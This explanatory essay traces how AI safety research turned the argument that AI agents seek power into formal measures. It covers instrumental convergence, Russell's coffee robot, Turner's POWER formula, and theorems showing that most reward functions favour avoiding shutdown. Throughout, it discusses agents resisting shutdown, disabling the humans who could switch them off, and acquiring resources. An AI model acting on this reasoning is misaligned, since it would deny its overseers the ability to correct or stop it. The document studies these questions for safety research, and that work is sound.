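# How power-seeking became a measurable concept in machine-learning safety research, 2021–2023

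## The claim about power before it was measured

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, which can be money, computing hardware, influence over people, or the ability to keep running when somebody wants to switch the machine off. The idea started as a philosophical argument about machines that did not yet exist. Whatever its goal, such a machine would do better with more resources and worse if it stopped running, so it would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience, turned that argument into things they could prove, count or test.

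### The original argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He told a workshop in March 2008 (transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*) that a system counts as intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however the system is built.

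Omohundro's example was a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to stop people turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more resources, which would help it play better, and to resist changes to its goal, which would lead it to play less chess. Omohundro added in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, and to companies and insect hives as well as machines.

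The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it helps the agent get something else. It is convergent if it raises the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. He discussed five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

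"Power" is a later umbrella term that does not appear on that list. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits Omohundro, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power, and treats it as one instance of Bostrom's thesis. The shorthand is reasonable, but it covers survival, resources and control over other people, and a measurement can easily capture one of these and miss the others.

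Russell's book *Human Compatible* focuses on control. In an article drawn from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that a superintelligent machine would try to prevent being switched off because it would fail at its objective if it were off, not because it wished to stay alive.

### Five things the argument needs

The argument depends on five conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An agent must pursue goals. It must seek power as a means to those goals, not as an end in itself. This tendency must hold across many different goals. It must bring the agent into conflict with the humans who would lose control. All of this must happen on a scale large enough to matter.

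Omohundro expected agents to pursue goals, for a reason he took from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up any better off by their own standards. An agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies. Bostrom was more cautious, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and consistency takes effort. Bostrom's argument is stronger, so goal pursuit remains an assumption to check for each kind of system.

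It is hard to observe that an agent wants power only as a means. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for such wants, since nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet most people file one to avoid trouble. An agent that values power for itself and an agent that merely uses it will behave alike for as long as power is useful, but they should behave differently once the job is done. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this point against Russell in a public exchange in 2019, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that once a robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off. Bostrom had already considered a similar case, in which an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources afterward to count them again and again. This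 assumes that the extra checking has no relevant downside for the agent and that no other action scores higher, so LeCun's point still holds for a machine that has some reason to avoid each check.

Omohundro applied the claim to "almost any" goal and Bostrom to "a wide range" of goals, and both allowed exceptions. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no use for survival, though Omohundro thought such "perverse" goals irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom noted that the agent's situation matters too. An agent without an easy way to gather resources may find it not worth the effort, and one surrounded by equally able rivals may find nothing left to take. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gave a way to count goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no meaning until someone specifies a set of them and a way to weight them. Turner and colleagues took up this problem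 in the theorem they published in 2021.

Conflict with humans follows only with further premises. Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that resources are limited, so an agent whose designers misspecify its objectives will compete with people for them. Bostrom thought that such an agent might cooperate only while cooperation served its goal, which makes good behaviour in one situation weak evidence about the next. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected in the 2019 exchange that killing people is a poor plan for any robot short of omnipotent, since people retaliate, and that an omnipotent one could just as well put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. That seems right, since the conflict that matters here is over control and does not require violence.

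The danger depends on scale. A chess robot that guards its own plug is a nuisance, and a small program that hoards coins in a video game might satisfy the first three parts of the argument without threatening anyone. Bostrom's alarming cases concern a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can launch self-copying spacecraft so easily that even marginal resources are worth fetching. He said that the strategic complications were not well understood for agents facing competitors of similar strength.

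Critics said this line of thought was anthropomorphic because it attributed human motives to machines that lack them. Zador and LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, said the worry projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

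Russell's reply answers the charge as stated, because he had derived the behaviour from the objective and had not assumed any instinct. It does not settle how often the behaviour would occur in machines that people actually build, and the two sides mostly talked past each other on that question. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concluded that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

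### The machine-learning vocabulary

Russell argued his side of the debate with a small problem, written in the notation that much of the later research uses. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an MDP as a set of states (where the robot is, whether it is still on), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Reinforcement learning is a family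 of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward.

Suppose that in Russell's example the errand takes ten steps, the human switches the robot off with probability 1 percent at each step, and delivered coffee is worth 1. A robot that ignores the button succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A robot that presses it before the human can act is certain to succeed. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button, even though nobody programmed the robot to want to survive.

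If the reward function subtracts 0.2 for pressing the button, pressing first is worth 0.8, less than the 0.90 for ignoring it, so the optimal policy leaves the human alone. This penalty is LeCun's remedy, a safeguard term in the objective. But if the risk of a switch-off rises to 3 percent a step, ignoring the button is worth only about 0.74, and pressing is optimal again. The designer has to anticipate every harmful shortcut and set the penalty high enough for every circumstance the robot will meet. Russell doubts that anyone can do this before the machine goes to work, while LeCun expects designers to correct the objective as problems surface.

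A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it produces answers by making such predictions over and over. At this stage, it has not been given a goal such as fetching coffee. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict what people will prefer. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) explain in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this second model then acts as the reward function, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The objective is therefore learned from people's choices, rather than written down as it would be for the coffee robot. Whether the finished model pursues any goal at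 all is a separate question, and the first part of Omohundro's argument depends on the answer.

### Constructs and their measurements

Psychologists had to measure attributes they could not observe directly, such as intelligence, long before AI researchers did. Intelligence is a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show up in their test performance. An operationalization is the rule that turns the construct into something countable, here the score on a particular set of questions. Construct validity is the degree to which that score captures intelligence rather than, say, schooling or reading speed.

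No single check establishes that a test measures intelligence. Its scores should agree with those from other intelligence tests and should not correlate with unrelated things. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments, and would have dropped it otherwise. Once evidence for the test had built up, they trusted a high score even when three teachers complained that the child was stupid. Researchers who set out to measure power-seeking in 2021 had no equivalent of the teachers' judgments to start from, because there was no set of machines that everybody agreed were power-seeking on which to try out a test.

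Power also had more than one meaning. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that people who seem to disagree about how to measure something may in fact disagree about what it is. They were writing about fairness, but the same problem can arise with power. One researcher might compute how many options an agent keeps open, while another counts answers to a questionnaire. Both might report on "power-seeking", but a difference between their results would not show which of them was wrong.

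Loose definitions are common across AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models. About 78 percent of the benchmark articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

Between 2021 and 2023 researchers used "power-seeking" in at least six ways:

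- In a theorem about MDPs, it is choosing actions that lead to states from which an agent could, on average, better achieve a range of goals.
- In the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about existential risk, it is gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.
- On research agendas, it is a behaviour to prevent, so that models avoid power or take no more than a task needs.
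- In questionnaires for language models, it is picking the answers that express a wish for power.
- In text games, it is a score for the power that a player's choices bring.
- In tests before release, it is whether a model can gather resources and copy itself when testers set it to try.

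## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

The MDP definition comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner and colleagues first posted in 2019 and presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve goals in general, give a formula for it, and prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep that ability. Their main example is an agent that avoids being switched off.

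Turner's plain-language companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, ties the definition to a school of philosophy that regards power as the capacity to bring about outcomes. Money gives a person power because it makes many plans easier. It would do little for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri, so whether something is a resource depends on the environment. An earlier formal treatment, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assumed that an agent's goals depend on "resources", which leaves open what a resource is and why a goal should depend on it. Turner and colleagues dropped that assumption and started only from states, actions and rewards.

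### The formula

An agent in an MDP usually gives less weight to distant rewards than to near ones. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 gives distant rewards much more weight than this.

One can measure how much an agent could achieve from a state s by drawing many reward functions at random, finding the highest discounted total reward any policy could collect from s under each, and averaging the results. Turner and colleagues call this the average optimal value. It is a flawed measure of power because it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and because it grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at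 every step has a total of 2 when γ is 1/2 and 100 when γ is 0.99, though it has no more control over events in the second case.

Their formula corrects both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is the randomly chosen reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward obtainable from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The factor in front rescales the remainder so that an agent collecting a reward of 1 at every future step has a POWER of 1, whatever its discount rate. The formula is undefined when γ is 0 or 1, so Turner and colleagues use its limit in those cases.

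POWER in capitals means this quantity, which depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. The simplest distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

### An example with numbers

The paper illustrates the formula with a small graph in which three of the states have different amounts of POWER, using γ = 1/2 and uniform rewards.

One of the three is a terminal state, where the agent stays forever. If its reward is r, the discounted total is r + r/2 + r/4 + ..., which equals 2r. Subtracting the starting state's reward leaves r, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ equals 1 at this discount rate. POWER is therefore the average value of r, a single draw between 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

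From the right-hand state, the agent can move to either of two other states and stay in whichever it prefers, so its reward at every future step is the larger of two draws. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, so the larger point lies on average at 2/3, which gives the right-hand state a POWER of about 0.67. By the same reasoning, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER approaches 1 as the agent gains options.

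The left-hand state also leads to two further states, A and B. The agent can stay in A, but from B it has to go to A on the next step. The higher of their two rewards averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. Half the time A has the higher reward, so the agent stays there and averages 2/3. The other half of the time, its best plan is to visit B first and then alternate between the two. At γ = 1/2, B then gets two-thirds of the total weight and A one-third, so the agent averages 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. Averaging the two cases gives 11/18, about 0.61.

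The right-hand state is worth more than the left-hand one because it offers everything the left offers plus the option of staying in the second state. The gap depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For an agent that cares only about the next step, both states are worth 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the left-hand state falls to 7/12 (about 0.58), while the right-hand state stays at 2/3 (about 0.67).

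### Seeking power is a comparison

In a given state and at a given discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads on average to states with more POWER. In the example, moving right seeks more POWER than moving left, and moving left seeks more than entering the terminal state. The definition sets no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking in itself.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* uses everyday cases to show what its definition implies. Suppose a clown steals millions of dollars from organized crime and then burns the money. The clown sought POWER by stealing the money, compared with leaving it alone, and gave up that POWER by burning it, but the definition does not apply to the episode as a whole. In another case, two roommates agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year.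 The first roommate gains POWER if only the near future counts, and the second does if the distant future counts.

A good policy does not seek POWER at every step. An optimal agent will normally give up options at some point to reach its goal, just as people earn money in order to spend it. Turner therefore asked what most agents would choose when one option leads to more POWER than another, rather than trying to prove that agents always gather power.

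Although POWER is defined in terms of optimal values, optimal policies do not always seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. An agent that cares about the long run can go north, to a state that keeps three final outcomes open, or northeast, to a state that keeps only two of them open. With uniform rewards, north has a POWER of 3/4 and northeast 2/3. Yet going northeast is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because an agent that wants either of the two shared outcomes gets there sooner that way.

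### What "most" means

Early versions of the paper used probabilities to count goals, which Omohundro and Bostrom had not done. They assumed that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution, which is hardly ever true of real tasks. The 2021 version replaced this assumption with orbits, a concept from algebra. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states.

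In an example game from the companion essay, the agent can eat candy, after which it has candy forever, or it can wait. If it waits, it can then choose between chocolate and a hug, and either one also lasts forever. The agent is assumed to care only about the long run, so the reward for the moment of waiting makes no difference. Any three different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to candy, chocolate and hug in six ways. Eating the candy is optimal in the two cases where candy gets the highest reward, and waiting is optimal in the other four.

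Four members of the orbit favour waiting and two favour the alternative, and the split is the same for any three different numbers. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. Members that are indifferent do not count. A tie is therefore enough for the basic result, though the theorems also give conditions under which the inequality is strict.

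This avoids having to weigh entirely different kinds of goals against each other, since each vote takes place within one finite orbit. It is also why the proofs rely on symmetry. If a reward function makes candy the best choice, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate produces another reward function in the same orbit that makes waiting the best choice. Every vote for candy is therefore matched by a vote for waiting, so candy can't get more votes than waiting. Reward functions that favor the hug add further votes for waiting, which no votes for candy match.

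These results do not predict what a particular agent will do. An agent designed to strongly prefer candy will eat the candy, whatever the other members of its orbit favor.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Turner and colleagues use this kind of matching to prove two groups of results. One group holds at every discount rate but has a demanding condition: one action must open up a part of the environment that contains a complete copy of what the other action opens up, with the same moves taking the same number of steps. In the numerical example, the right side of the graph contains such a copy of the left side, so going right both seeks POWER and tends to be optimal.

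The other group includes Theorem 6.13, which applies to agents that maximize their average reward per step over the long run. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on its route. The agent may settle in one state, circle among several, or, if chance plays a part, divide its time among states in fixed proportions. Suppose one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger. Suppose also that neither set shares states with outcomes outside the two. Then ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions.

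According to Corollary 6.14, if an agent could stay forever in any of several states, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. If shutdown is modeled as one such state, which the machine cannot leave, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, even if none of them mentions survival.

An early version of the paper quantified the result using a small grid from the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent can settle in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares enough about the future avoids shutdown for 10 out of 11 reward functions. The proportion is the same if the agent must first take some complicated action to prevent shutdown, because a few steps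 have a negligible effect on a long-run average. Adding more states brings the proportion closer to 1.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a similar count for a Tic-Tac-Toe position in which every move but one ends the game. The remaining move leaves five more final positions to choose from. When rewards for final positions are random, that move is optimal half of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Most of those reward functions assign value to final patterns on the board without regard to winning, and an agent that keeps playing can reach more patterns.

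In Pac-Man, a player who touches a ghost without a power-up dies. If the "game over" screen then stays up forever, thousands of other long-run patterns of play are available only to a player who avoids the ghosts, so most reward functions make avoiding them optimal. As in Tic-Tac-Toe, these are arbitrary reward functions over what is on the screen, and the game's own score is just one of them. A simplified version of the theorem does not cover this case, because a player who survives now can still die later, so the two sets of outcomes overlap. The full theorem allows for this overlap.

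All of these counts depend on how the modeller defines the states. Fewer goals favour shutdown because the model treats it as one state among many. But the world continues after shutdown, and an agent whose goal concerns the world might care what happens next. If the model distinguished between the different futures after shutdown, "off" would be many states, and the modeller would have to count again. The opposite problem arises when every policy ends in the same state, as with a robot that will wear out whatever it does. There is then only one long-run outcome, so the theorem about long-run outcomes does not favour any action over another.

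The choice of states can even give every state the same POWER. Suppose a customer-service chatbot's state is the full transcript so far, and it can always add any message from the same list. Every transcript then has the same structure of possible continuations. If the rewards for transcripts are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER, so no message leads to more POWER than another. In reality, some messages would give the chatbot more influence over the customer, but this model doesn't represent the customer.

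### An older measure called empowerment

Researchers in robotics and artificial life already had a formal measure of an agent's control over its surroundings that did not depend on a reward function. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani describe this measure, called empowerment, as the greatest amount of information that an agent's next n actions could carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic environment, this equals the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about in n steps. An agent with 8 reachable observations has an empowerment of 3 bits, and a trapped agent has zero.

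Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires choosing a horizon, n, and that the choice can be arbitrary. In one of their graphs, empowerment takes one value when n is even and another when n is odd, so it doesn't converge as n increases. POWER uses a discount rate instead of a fixed horizon, and it does converge in the same graph.

They also describe two graphs in which the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. In the first graph, its choice of intermediate state restricts which later state it can reach. In the second, it can choose the two separately. The agent can reach the same number of states after any given number of steps in both graphs, so empowerment is the same too. But an agent that wants a particular intermediate state and a particular later state can always have both in the second graph, and sometimes has to give one up in the first.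 POWER is higher in the second graph, which seems right.

Turner and colleagues grant that one could adjust empowerment to handle such cases. They claim only that POWER, a measure built from optimal values, suits MDPs better. Empowerment has the advantage of not requiring a distribution over goals.

### Measuring POWER in mazes

The paper's examples are small enough to solve by hand. In 2022 the company Gladstone AI released POWERplay, open-source software for estimating POWER in larger environments. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) credits POWERplay with making power-seeking incentives measurable and reproducible in reinforcement learning, though only at the scale of gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of square cells.

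The programs draw reward functions that give each cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1, find the optimal policy for each, and average the results. Gladstone AI began with a three-by-three grid in which the agent can stay still or move one cell up, down, left or right. The agent had more POWER in the centre than in a corner. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it has five options in the centre and three in a corner, so its POWER is 5/6 in the centre and 3/4 in a corner.

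In a maze, the distribution of POWER depended on how far ahead the agent looked. With γ at 0.01, POWER was lowest at dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions, which all had about the same POWER. With γ at 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which no other cell was far away. Gladstone AI found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

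These measurements give POWER some validity as a construct, since they agree with what most people would say about where in a maze it is good to be. But the programs compute what a perfect agent could achieve from each cell. Nobody trained an agent and watched where it went, so the measurements are not observations of power-seeking.

Gladstone AI also extended the definition to two agents, a human and a more capable AI. Even when their final goals were unrelated, states that were more useful to one tended to be less useful to the other. This result bears on whether power-seeking leads to conflict with humans, which the single-agent theorems do not cover. However, the evidence comes from a few small grids, and the researchers chose both the two-agent definition of POWER and the distribution of goals.

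### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues state many of the limits themselves. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must see everything relevant about the state it is in, as it can in Pac-Man, where the whole maze is visible. Most real tasks do not meet the second condition. A household robot, for example, cannot see into the next room.

Another limitation is that the theorems are about optimal policies, those that no other policy could beat, and programs that learn by trial and error rarely find one. The definition of POWER also assumes optimal policies. For any given person, there is a policy under which they buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that this person has the power to win the lottery.

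An appendix proposes a version of POWER that is relative to what an agent knows how to do, and illustrates it with an environment that has five final states. Two of them are nearly impossible to find, because only one action out of an astronomical number leads to each. With uniform rewards and a long time horizon, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it has learned how to reach the three easy states it gets 3/4, and with complete knowledge it would get 5/6. The two versions of POWER can also disagree about which side of the environment gives an agent more power. The side with both hidden states has only one of the easy ones, so it offers more than the other side to an agent with complete knowledge, but less to a realistic one.

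Counting every permutation in an orbit equally raises a different difficulty. The orbit of a reward function for making coffee includes many that nobody would write down, such as one that pays a robot to stand in a particular corner holding an empty mug. A majority of an orbit might be mostly goals like that. In an early version of the paper, Turner and colleagues considered whether power-seeking might be rare among more plausible goals, and suspected that it was not. Their examples were rewards for each time an agent cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine for a deadly virus, none of which a deactivated agent can collect.

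That is a reasonable guess for rewards that keep coming, but less convincing for a task that ends, as LeCun's robot's does once it has brought the coffee. Turner and colleagues also said their theorems do not show how hard it would be to train power-seeking away by rewarding good behaviour, though they expected it to be difficult.

The theorems do not establish when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from anyone else. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent can seek POWER by avoiding a ghost, which harms nobody. An early draft contained a theorem, summarized in its text as meaning that far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources, but a later draft reduced this to a conjecture. The published paper says only that control over the environment will "often" involve resisting shutdown and "perhaps" monopolizing resources.

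One doubt about the definition is that averaging over many goals measures how versatile an agent's position is, rather than how formidable the agent is. A machine built only to make paperclips might be useless for any other purpose and still be very powerful in the ordinary sense, if it were good enough at getting paperclips made. The single-agent definition also handles bargaining badly, because it treats other people as a fixed part of the environment whose reactions the modeller has already specified. In bargaining, giving up an option can make a person stronger. For example, a car buyer who can prove that he cannot pay more than $5,000 may get a better price than one who is free to pay $10,000.

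### From superintelligence to symmetry

Omohundro and Bostrom had made a claim about advanced minds, but the theorem in the NeurIPS paper "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is about the structure of environments. Its only assumption about intelligence is that the agent acts optimally, so it applies to a perfect player of Tic-Tac-Toe as well as to a superintelligence. The result depends on whether one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of the part another action leads to.

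This made the claim much easier to check, because anyone can determine whether a given finite MDP has the symmetry. In some environments, most reward functions do not favour the more powerful option. The theorem is also a stronger reply to the charge of anthropomorphism than Russell had been able to give, since its proof uses permutations and does not refer to instincts or urges. However, it assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it perfectly, and it does not cover conflict with humans or large-scale danger.

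Turner sometimes described the result in stronger terms. In the summary of his 2022 dissertation, he reasons that since most agent goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" after deployment. This does not follow from the theorem alone, which counts permutations. Estimating how likely engineers are to build a given kind of agent also requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. Later readers have been more careful. Clark, for example, uses the theorem to support an argument about human control over AI, but notes that it applies to most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all of them.

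The dissertation also extended the results to decision procedures that are not optimal. Outside critics such as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, asked how much these theorems show about the risk from real systems. After NeurIPS accepted their paper, Turner and colleagues revised it to warn that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real systems learn.

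## Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

Two later papers tried to extend the result from optimal agents to trained ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examined which goals an agent could have after training. Both papers kept the method of counting permutations, and philosophers have since questioned whether this method can predict what any actual system will do.

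### Decision procedures that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli treat an agent as a procedure that takes a setting, which can be a reward function or anything else that steers the choice, and returns a probability for each outcome. Their simplified version of Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: a nearby ghost kills the player at once, the player escapes and ends up with a cherry, or the player escapes and ends up with an apple.

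Suppose the agent chooses the ending with the most utility, and death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. The agent walks into the ghost. If the designer swaps death's value with either fruit's, the agent goes for that fruit instead. Four of the six ways to assign these values lead to survival, the same count as for candy, chocolate and a hug.

A procedure is retargetable from death to survival if there is a permutation that turns every setting under which it favours death into one under which it favours survival. By the same matching argument as before, the procedure then favours survival under at least as many settings in every orbit as it favours death. If n different permutations do this, always produce allowed settings, and never produce the same setting twice, it favours survival under at least n times as many settings as it favours death.

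None of this requires the agent to be competent. A procedure that picks one of the three endings at random is retargetable, because it favours survival under every setting and so there is no preference for death to reverse. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is also retargetable. A procedure that always picks death is not, because no setting changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one, any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable towards the larger set.

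The theorem is much more general as a result, but it no longer requires a system to want power as a means to something else, as the original argument did. The random procedure has no goals, and it survives more often only because there are more ways to survive than to die.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how the idea might apply to learning programs. In this Atari game, the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is known to be hard for programs that learn by trial and error because rewards are rare.

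The player starts with five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. An agent that takes the move with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" under at least four times as many settings as lead it to choose "down". The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries out the moves, estimates their rewards and sticks with the one it estimates to be best. If climbing down the ladder is the only way to stay alive, we would expect the agent to usually die if we count moves, but to usually climb down if we count long-run outcomes. Which count is right depends on whether changing the setting redirects the agent's next move or its long-run outcome. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful.

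An agent that maximizes the reward for its final screen will leave the first room under the great majority of reward functions. After 1,000 steps, it could be looking at far more different screens outside the room than inside it, because it can reach more rooms, scores and collections of items by leaving.

Whether the theorems apply to a learning algorithm depends on how well it explores. Suppose the designer sets a fixed reward for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave, and it is not retargetable in this sense. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room with the key found there, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword, and swapping the two makes the agent get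 the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more widely, to be even more retargetable.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022) argues that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. According to the paper, the agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn the complicated steps needed to resist shutdown, and they would become less safe as they improved. The paper calls part of this speculation, and its evidence from the game Montezuma's Revenge is thin, since it consists of reasoning about what each algorithm can reach. The paper also notes that the results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals are good. For example, people would want a robot mapmaker to avoid being deactivated.

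### Reward and what an agent learns

The counts so far are of settings that a designer might choose, such as reward functions. However, a trained agent need not pursue the reward its designer chose, as Turner argued in a 2022 essay that Turner and Tadepalli summarize in a footnote. Reward during training shapes how the agent acts in new situations, but it does not guarantee that the agent will try to get reward there.

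In an online exchange, a commenter told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The commenter argued that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have people born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note conceding that the commenter had been right and that his failure to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems were informative about the goals an agent represents internally and plans with, though not about optimal policies for a reward function.

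The theorems still hold despite this change of mind, but anyone applying them to a trained agent now needs to know what goals the agent has learned.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training. They use "goal" as the researcher Richard Ngo does, to mean internal representations of outcomes the agent favours or disfavours. For simplicity, they treat the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training.

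"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides the states of the environment into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if it makes the trained agent's action the best one in every visited state. The agent's behaviour in training fits all the goals in this set equally well, so that behaviour cannot reveal which goal the agent has learned.

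Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose an agent is in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it enters a final state and collects that state's reward once. If it carries on, it can reach recurrent states, which it can keep returning to. Because later rewards are discounted, later visits to a recurrent state must also count for less.

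For example, an agent might receive a reward of 6 for shutting down, or a reward of 1 for each visit to a recurrent state, with discounted visits that add up to five. Shutting down then earns 6 and carrying on earns 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 1 and carrying on earns 30, so the agent carries on.

The swap works in general, provided that the agent's discounted visits to the recurrent state add up to more than one. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be larger than the recurrent state's, because the agent could collect the recurrent state's reward more than once. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward and the agent can still collect it more than once, so shutdown can no longer be best. The agent visited neither state in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible.

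Each suitable recurrent state provides a different swap, so with n of them, every compatible goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour avoiding it. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 percent with nine suitable states and 99 percent with 99. An agent that discounts the future less has more suitable states. A state where the agent can stay once it arrives qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away at a discount rate of 0.9, or at most 459 steps away at 0.99.

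### Testing the assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a uniformly random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high, so that the agent cares about the distant future.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

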